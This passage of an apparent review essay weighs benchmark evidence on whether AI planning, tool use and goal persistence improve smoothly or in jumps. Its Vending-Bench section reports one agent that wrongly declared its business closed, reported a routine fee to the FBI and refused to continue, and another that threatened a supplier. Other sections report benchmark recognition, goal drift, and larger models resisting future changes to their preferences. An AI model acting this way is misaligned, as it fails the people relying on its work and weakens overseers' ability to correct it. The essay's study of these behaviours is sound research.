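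The fully trained agent could also go from failure to success without any change in its weights. On 200 levels designed to punish short-sighted moves, it solved none when it had to move immediately and the vast majority when it was given extra computation before moving. In a similar set of levels, where an obvious first push would block a corridor, longer corridors required more computation. The agent searched backward from the far end of the corridor and detected the problem only when the search reached the entrance. The search advanced gradually with each step of computation, but the agent's first move changed abruptly from wrong to right.

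### Planning written out in words

Extra computation has a similar effect on language models that write out their plans. The standard test is Blocksworld, in which a model must give a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks into a required pattern. One illegal move makes the whole plan invalid, so scoring is all-or-nothing.

*PlanBench* (2022) made Blocksworld a common benchmark for language models and reports that even GPT-4 failed most of the test cases. Its developers kept testing new models on the same 600 problems, each with three to five blocks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of them. It also solved 52.8% of the problems when the actions and objects had misleading names, while earlier models had solved only a few percent. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) treated o1 as a different kind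 of system from ordinary language models because both its training and the way it produced answers seemed to have changed. However, o1's success rate still fell quickly on longer Blocksworld problems.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a much harder test, with 360 new problems from eight domains. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 moves. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In a second version, random strings replaced all the meaningful names:

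| Model | Problems solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the ordinary version and nearly matched it on the version with random names. Memory of published puzzles does not explain this well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the domains despite the random names, but on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than in the ordinary version.

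The rise in planning scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may be less sudden than it looks. Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably caused it, but they did not test OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o1, and models from other companies scored between the two. GPT-5's planning ability also varied by domain. It solved all 45 problems in a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 10 of 45 in one about painting floor tiles. All-or-nothing scoring of plans that run to hundreds of moves also makes the rise steeper.

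Later models get perfect scores on some of these tests. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 difficult Blocksworld problems, while two conventional planners with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13.

The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the choice of model. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15% of mazes with reasoning switched off and 92% at the low setting. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 2% and 6% at every setting, though they may have had trouble reading the images rather than planning a route. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about systems that change from one state to another. In one of its harder tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11% at medium effort, 44% at high and 65% at the highest setting. Without the intermediate settings, this steep slope might have looked like a jump. A user or developer can change the effort setting, and with it the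 model's performance, after training has ended.

A threshold for planning is also hard to define with a single quantity. Plan length is a poor choice, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) explains. Long plans for moving balls between rooms repeat a simple pattern, whereas short Blocksworld plans can be difficult because achieving one part of the goal undoes another.

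Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that planning may not even be one ability. They gave 1,040 questions about planning problems to models with up to 27 billion parameters and compared statistical explanations of the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best explanation used two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gave each question a difficulty on both, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a correct answer is then

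σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

One ability concerns single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The other concerns the whole problem, such as which situations are reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. The first improved with model size and with written reasoning, but the second barely changed. The success rate is the product of the two, so raising the first from 0.5 to 0.95 while the second stays at 0.2 raises the success rate only from 10% to 19%. On questions like these, larger models would keep failing until the second ability improved, and their scores could then rise quickly. The frontier models that now solve whole planning problems may already have improved in this way, but Huang and colleagues did not test them.

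They also compared the models' answers with their internal activity. When asked whether a proposed answer was valid, the models were right about 50% of the time, but a probe of their internal activity was right about 66% of the time. The models therefore contained some relevant information that they did not use in their answers, like the Qwen-3 models that had features for "accountant" but still wrote "a". Better elicitation might make such a model plan correctly without being larger.

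## Tool use: a threshold that moves with training

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Toolformer* that language models benefited from most tools only once they had about 775 million parameters. This apparent threshold in scale came from a single training method. With later methods, smaller models have learned to call tools, and some larger ones have not benefited from having them.

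### The figure of 775 million parameters

In the Toolformer method, a model produces its own training examples. It sees a few human-written examples for each tool and inserts possible tool calls into ordinary text. A program runs the calls, and the researchers keep those that help the model predict the text that follows. Let L⁺ be the loss on that text when the model sees the call and its result, and L⁻ the loss when it does not see the result. A call stays in the training data only if

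L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen cutoff. For example, if a text says that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, a calculator call that returns 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the text with the remaining calls.

To study the effect of size, Schick and colleagues applied the method to four GPT-2 models, with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and to GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion. The models could use a question-answering system, a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine. Each model completed factual statements, solved maths problems and answered general questions, once with tool calls enabled and once without. Below 775 million parameters, the scores were similar with and without tools. From that size up, tools helped, and larger models used them better. In the main experiments, which offered five tools, GPT-J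 scored 14.8% on one set of maths problems with calls disabled and 40.4% with calls enabled.

The Wikipedia search engine was an exception because it also helped smaller models. Schick and colleagues suggest that it is easier to use than the other tools. More practice may also have helped, since at the same cutoff the method kept about 60 times as many search calls as calculator calls. But the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each tool, so the difference in the actual training data may have been smaller.

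These results cannot show whether the onset was abrupt, because they include only one model at each size and none between 355 and 775 million parameters. The benefit also depended on a setting unrelated to size. A model normally writes the most likely next token, but Toolformer started a tool call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely. On one set of web questions, GPT-J under the normal rule called a tool for 8.5% of questions and scored 0.4 points higher than without tools. When the opening token only had to be among the three most likely, the same model, with the same weights, called a tool for 99.3% of questions and scored 7.4 points higher than without tools.

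### Smaller models with better training

Evidence that training changes the size a model needs to use tools well predates Toolformer. In an experiment from *ReAct* (2022), described in *FireAct* (2023), a fine-tuned PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat a prompted one with 540 billion on a question-answering test. *ReAct* also found that tool-using models generally kept improving with more training, while models that answered without tools soon got worse.

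In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 2022 model with 350 million parameters, well below Toolformer's threshold. They used 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that involve thousands of online services. The model passed 77.55% of ToolBench's test tasks, compared with 26% for ChatGPT. The comparison favors the small model, which was trained for this benchmark, and another language model judged the answers without running the calls. Jhandi and colleagues doubt that the skill would carry over to other tools.

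*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used broader tests and no human-written training tasks. Training started with two copies of the same model. The generator writes tasks, each with a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the solver attempts them. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator most for tasks that the solver gets right in 25% to 75% of its attempts, so the tasks become harder as the solver improves. The table gives the solver's average accuracy on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

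| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| 3 billion | 44.0% | 48.5% |

After training, the smallest model beat the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, accuracy rose most steeply between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, by 19 points. After training, it rose by less than one point over that range, but by 17 points between 0.5 and 1.5 billion. A threshold placed at the steepest rise would therefore fall at a smaller size after training. It might move again with more training, since the largest model was still improving when Acikgoz and colleagues extended the training.

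The result for 0.5 billion parameters does not strictly contradict Toolformer, which measured whether calls improved the final answer. The five benchmarks instead check whether a call names the right function and arguments. Qwen2.5 is also much newer than GPT-2, so better pretraining may explain part of the difference. After training, the smallest model scored 64% on one benchmark and 14% on another, so no single figure describes how well it calls tools.

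The widest comparison across sizes comes from Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*. They trained six Qwen3 models on three public collections of tool calls, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. A model got credit only if it reproduced every correct call. On the collection called xLAM, with training and test examples from the same source, the scores were:

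| Parameters | No added training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.0% | 79.2% | 85.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 68.1% | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| 4 billion | 76.6% | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| 8 billion | 75.3% | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| 14 billion | 77.8% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| 32 billion | 78.3% | 85.8% | 88.7% |

With supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model beat an untrained model 53 times its size. Fine-tuning small models may therefore also help forecast what larger models will do. None of the three columns contains a jump, even though the scoring is all-or-nothing. The largest step is 8.5 points, between the untrained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *GenesisFunc* (2026) also reports smooth improvement in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without fine-tuning.

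Supervised fine-tuning did best in 15 of 18 comparisons in which the training and test examples came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, reinforcement learning did best in 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over supervised fine-tuning was less than one point. The choice of training examples could matter much more than the choice of method. Supervised fine-tuning on Glaive, a collection in which most examples need no tool call, lowered the smallest model's xLAM score from 66.0% to 45.5%.

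In one set of results from Laskar and colleagues, scores change abruptly between model sizes, but in both directions. After reinforcement learning on a collection called ToolACE, the models scored 46.8%, 73.5%, 41.4%, 77.3%, 79.3% and 57.0% on xLAM, from smallest to largest. A plot of only the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters would show a 36-point jump, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored almost as well as the 8-billion one, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored much worse. Chance differences between training runs could produce this pattern, as they did in the experiments with hundreds of seeds. Laskar and colleagues report only one score for each combination, so we cannot tell whether chance explains it here.

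### Changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model use tools more or less often, depending on whether they help it earn rewards. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six kinds of task. On web research, tool calls increased sharply because the agent could not memorise everything a search might return. On database queries, calls fell within several dozen training steps because the agent had learned to predict the results of simple queries and no longer needed to run them.

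Tool use rises similarly during training on mathematics problems where tools are useful. In *ReTool* (2025), the share of problems on which a model wrote code rose to nearly 98%. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) gave a model a calculator for a puzzle that required combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Under one form of reinforcement learning, calculator calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

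Xu and Wang's most successful method raised the share of puzzles the model solved on its first attempt from 35.8% to 66.0%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. The model could already solve most of these puzzles occasionally, and reinforcement learning made success more reliable. When every attempt at a puzzle failed, the training had little to reinforce. This kind of training mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows, which is a reason to expect gradual gains in tool use.

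More capable tool use does not always involve more calls or a wider range of tools. In *CoRT* (2025), training lowered the average number of code blocks per answer from 4.4 to about 3.5 for one starting model and raised it from 1.9 to about 2.7 for another. In *CodeScout* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter agent first used a variety of commands to search code, but relied mostly on two after about 200 training steps.

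Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, tested the effect of the starting point directly. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with different numbers of tool calls, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. The tools let the model enlarge part of an image or run code. All three copies ended with an accuracy of 66% to 68%, but they used tools very differently:

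| Calls in each tool-using example | Tool use before reinforcement learning | Tool use after | Effect of tools on accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 75% | 0.0 points |
| 2 or 3 | 59% | 21% | −2.9 points |
| 4 or more | 51% | 5% | −2.7 points |

The last column compares accuracy with the tools enabled and disabled, as Schick and colleagues did. None of these models gained accuracy from the tools, even though they are about nine times as large as the smallest Toolformer model that benefited from all its tools.

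Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reasoning before each call, which was much shorter in the examples with many calls. They then kept only the many-call examples with the longest reasoning per call, which made up about a quarter of the training text. After the same reinforcement learning, tools raised the model's score by 1.2 points, whereas before they had lowered it by 2.7. Changing the training examples had moved the model across Toolformer's threshold without changing its size.

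They also derived an equation for the rate at which tool use changes. Let I be the share of attempts at a question that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of attempts without one. Under idealised training that rewards only correct answers,

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows if C is greater than D and shrinks if it is smaller. The point where C equals D may look like a natural threshold, but tool use changes very slowly near it. Under the same assumptions, training removes wrong attempts and leaves the right ones in their original proportions, so tool use eventually settles at

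I₀C₀ / (I₀C₀ + (1 − I₀)D₀)

where the zeros mark starting values. If half the attempts use a tool and attempts without one are right 50% of the time, tool use settles at about 52% when C₀ is 55% and at about 47% when C₀ is 45%. Crossing the point where C equals D therefore produces no jump. The three real runs diverged much further, but the equation treats each question separately, whereas in a real network training on one question affects the answers to others.

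The most abrupt changes in these studies are losses of tool use. Without a specially designed reward, Jiang and colleagues' visual agent stopped using tools within a few training steps. With one of Xu and Wang's methods, tool use collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to unstable updates. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports the closest thing to a sudden gain. Its models at first wrote less code and then much more, and correct answers that used code rose sharply. But over 90% of those answers involved running code only once, so the gain was in a simple form of tool use.

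### When stronger models pass up a tool

In all these experiments, the model knew which tools it had. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, studied whether models discover a useful tool on their own. They divide the probability of success S into four parts:

S = C × R × E + G

Here C is "curiosity", the chance that the model collects the parts of the tool. R is "recognition", the chance that it builds the tool once it has the parts, and E is "efficiency", the chance that it succeeds once it has built the tool. G is the chance that it succeeds without the tool. One of these probabilities can fall without lowering the overall success rate if another rises.

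The first test is a game with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door yields a random key and a fragment of some material. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces the key to any door. The limit on actions is about 20% above the number expected for finding every key without the machine. Larger models generally won more often. Curiosity and efficiency also generally rose with size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku, and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters built it less often than one with 4 billion.

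The second test isolates recognition. The models had to do long division and could call between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which would supposedly give the answer. Every call actually returned "no result", and the researchers afterwards treated each tool in turn as the useful one. Larger Qwen3.5 models found the useful tool less often, with recognition falling from 0.29 at 2 billion parameters to 0.10, 0.05 and then 0.02 at 27 billion. Over the same range, their overall success rate rose from 0.46 to 0.88.

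"Recognition" is a somewhat misleading name for this measure, because a model can score low when it has little need for a tool. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. Its recognition rose from 0.02 to 0.60 when the prompt specified that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, which suggests that it was able to search for the tool but had little reason to without that information.

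In the older Qwen3 family, recognition fell from 0.93 at 8 billion parameters to 0.06 at 32 billion, and the larger model passed up tools it needed, since it solved none of the problems by hand. If tool use appeared once models reached a certain size, recognition should have risen instead. The same hint in the prompt raised the larger model's recognition to 0.85, so a regulator who tested without the hint would have badly underestimated it. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues caution that their samples are modest and that both environments are artificial. They also switched off written reasoning in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models for the division test, which may have made the models less likely to explore.

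### One ability or several

Using a tool well involves deciding whether to call one, choosing it, giving it the right input and interpreting the result. These skills do not always improve together. Hu and colleagues had another language model judge samples of their agents' work on a visual maths benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on examples filtered for longer reasoning used code results correctly 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the agent trained on unfiltered examples. But its first tool call was justified in only 47% of cases, compared with 63% for the other agent. On a second benchmark, the agent trained on filtered examples did better on both measures.

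Workplace tasks also separate tool use from common-sense reasoning. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts retailer. Weaker models often gave tools the wrong input. When searching for high-priority support tickets, for instance, GPT-4o entered "high" in the status field. Stronger models rarely made such mistakes and failed mostly at common-sense reasoning. The best of them, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of the tasks.

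In one task, several models correctly searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", but the name had no space in the database. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the empty result and reported that the shop did not carry the cards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches. Both would have scored the same on a test of tool calls alone. Ritchie and colleagues rank tool use below planning and adaptability in their hierarchy, but note that the levels overlap and models do not master them strictly in order.

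The model size at which tools begin to help depends on the tool, the training and even the wording of the prompt, so Toolformer's threshold of 775 million parameters is not a general boundary between models that use tools and models that do not.

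## Persistent goal pursuit: how it is measured and how it changes

Persistent goal pursuit is the hardest of the three components to measure. An agent that fails a long task may lack a skill the task needs, or may have the skill but stop using it, and its score can be the same in both cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for any test that compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones. Time horizon doesn't separate the two causes either, because it measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent persists.

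### How much of its skill a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test the skills a task needs one at a time, estimate how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare this estimate with what it actually achieves:

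GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R* is the model's estimated result if it used its skills fully. A score of 1 means the model uses all its skill, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm tall, so random choices give an average of 16 cm. If a model could average 17.8 cm with careful measurement but averages 17.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring, and could average at most 17.2 cm, would score 1 for the same average height.

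To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who misjudges each block's height by one of these errors and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. In harder tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and some of these tasks also required it to build the towers. While it was building, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared as distractions.

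Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, although no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement themselves.

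The models ranked in roughly the same order by goal-directedness on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test closer to everyday persistence, in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. It was only weakly related to skill. Instructions affected it moderately. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills would allow.

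The study cannot show whether goal-directedness rises gradually or in a jump, because it compares eight models from three companies rather than one model at a series of sizes. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This mostly affected smaller models and may have removed some of their least persistent runs. The estimate of R* can be wrong too, because a model that makes little effort on the separate skill tests will appear less skilled, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is.

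Looking inside a model may eventually help to separate skill from effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* tested an agent's behaviour and probed its internal activity for information about the goal. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals could affect it. Nobody has yet used this method to compare goal pursuit across model sizes.

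### Goal drift under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. They instructed an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and made the two goals incompatible. The agent received news stories and emails over 30 simulated quarters that favoured the other goal but contained no direct order to change goals.

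The drift score is the share of the budget the agent invests according to its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Stronger instructions, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, greatly reduced drift in every model. The more capable models did not always drift less. With the weaker instructions and the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

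The order was different when an agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. With strong instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep old investments they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

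Length alone does not seem to cause much of this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower. When they filled the record with meaningless answers from the agent, drift increased with the number of answers. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but here agents continue an old goal, not just old mistakes.

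*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models and even more explicit instructions. GPT-4o mini still drifted over 30 steps, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed zero or almost zero drift. This looks like a jump between generations, but there are too few models to tell. The models tested do not form a series of increasing size, and a model that scores zero cannot show further improvement. Arike and colleagues had already advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

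The newer models were also less steady than their scores of zero suggest. When Menon and colleagues had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. Versions that wrote out their reasoning resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions specified that the whole budget, including existing investments, had to serve the goal. Some apparent drift may therefore be uncertainty about what the instructions require.

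One experiment did produce a sharp split between agents that switched goals and agents that did not. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its instructions to require low emissions. Over the next ten steps, agents almost always followed one goal perfectly instead of mixing the two. The GPT and Gemini models switched to low emissions, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. With written reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too. A user can therefore move a model across this split by changing a setting, much as the effort setting changes how well a model plans.

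The results also varied with the environment. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent ranked emergency room patients and had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pressured it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift more easily here than in the investment test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning was among the models that drifted, although it had stayed steady under ordinary pressure in the investment test. Both simulations tested only a choice between two goals, so the results may not carry over to more complicated work.

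A drift score can also reflect a model's preferences. An agent that stops putting insured patients first may do so because it objects to the goal rather than because it has forgotten it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studied agents that had to write software while obeying a constraint in their instructions. The agents drifted much more in one direction than in the other, and the paper identified the model's values, outside pressure and the accumulated record as likely causes. More persistence is not always safer. Menon and colleagues point out that models' inability to hold a goal over long periods currently limits how well they could carry out a deception.

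### Running a business for a simulated year

Long simulations test whether an agent can keep working towards a goal that nobody is arguing against. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each step is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens.

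Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. It assumed an order had arrived while the goods were still on their way, and could not stock the machine. After about 18 simulated days, it declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused further requests to continue.

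Other models failed in different ways after similar mistakes. In one run, o3-mini stopped calling its tools in the correct format and spent around 1,300 messages only describing what it was about to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods the supplier had in fact sent. Models recovered in a few runs, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed that a delivery email had arrived after it first tried to stock the machine.

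Lapses in both skill and persistence contributed to these failures. Misreading a delivery date is an error of skill, but an agent that kept to its goal could have checked the stock again the next day. Memory limits do not fully explain the collapses, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its working memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. Removing the daily fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales, since it tended to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day.

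The average scores don't show that runs of the same model can split between success and failure. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run of five and failed within a few days in the others. This split is between runs of a single trained model rather than between training seeds, but here too the average score can rise gradually as more runs succeed.

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its original Vending-Bench, extends the simulation to a full year and makes it harder, with suppliers who may cheat or go out of business and customers who can demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. The table shows selected results. The highest comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, and several others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

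| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The best scores have risen gradually. When GPT-6 Astra held the record, a straight line rising $822 a month fitted the successive records well (R² = 0.95). Single steps could still be large. GPT-6 Astra beat the next model on the leaderboard by about $4,300, or five months' progress at that rate. The line includes only record holders, so it leaves out later models that scored lower. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the earlier Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth.

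At these levels, the score may no longer mainly measure persistence. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and also find good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 bargained weakly, ordered in small quantities and paid about 40% more than necessary. It also recognised the benchmark, recalled details from the original paper, and treated complaints and failed suppliers as traps. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution only partly explains its low score.

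Vending-Bench 2 also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders than the original did, so some of the new steadiness may come from these tools rather than the models. Scores could still rise a lot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best score in the table.

It is also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes in a review of such tests. Some newer benchmarks therefore record progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions. Results from real businesses are even harder to interpret. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with ideas for companies and run them with real money. One of these companies, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. A poor business idea could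 explain such a result as easily as a lack of persistence.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

These tests all concern goals that people gave to an agent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also have stable preferences that nobody assigned to them. They listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

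They then tried to explain each model's answers with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the model values it. Because the answers vary, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted numbers predict the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

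Mazeika and colleagues found that this accuracy rose steadily with scale. Contradictory cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became much rarer, making up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also more consistently valued intermediate steps as means to an end, and were less willing to accept future changes to their preferences.

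This rise is gradual, and with 23 models the evidence is much broader than for goal drift. But the plot of cycles, like several others in the paper, measures scale by scores on the MMLU exam, which stay flat and then rise as models grow. If coherence and exam scores both rose suddenly at the same model size, the plot could still look smooth. It therefore shows that coherence rises with general ability, but doesn't rule out a sharp rise as training computation increases. Part of the rise may also come from better reading comprehension, since a model that doesn't understand the options can't choose between them consistently.

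Measured preferences could also depend on how the prompt is written. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by varying the language, spelling, option labels and wording of their questions, and by inserting the questions into long software-engineering records. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed, which is reassuring about superficial changes, but the checks covered only these two models.

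A change of emphasis can have much larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a choice between individual and group interests. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other, and some model families were much more sensitive than others. This suggests that a model can rank outcomes consistently in one format and choose differently when the same situation appears in another, though it does not refute the finding about coherence, which came from a different task.

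A model's stable ranking of outcomes may not influence what it does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, but these questions were about hypothetical choices, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested motivation more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They offered models outcomes that those models had ranked highly in return for better essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and had a panel of other models judge the quality without knowing what had been offered. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that a model will work for what it prefers. The steady rise in coherence therefore doesn't measure how persistently models pursue goals.

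## Whether successive frontier models improve smoothly or in jumps

Planning, tool use and persistence are parts of agentic capability, but a law would apply to whole models. If agency arrived suddenly, the record of successive frontier models (the most capable of their time) should show a gap in agentic capability, with few models in between. The longest such record for agents is METR's series of time horizons, which runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from late 2026.

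### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, making a financial program run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

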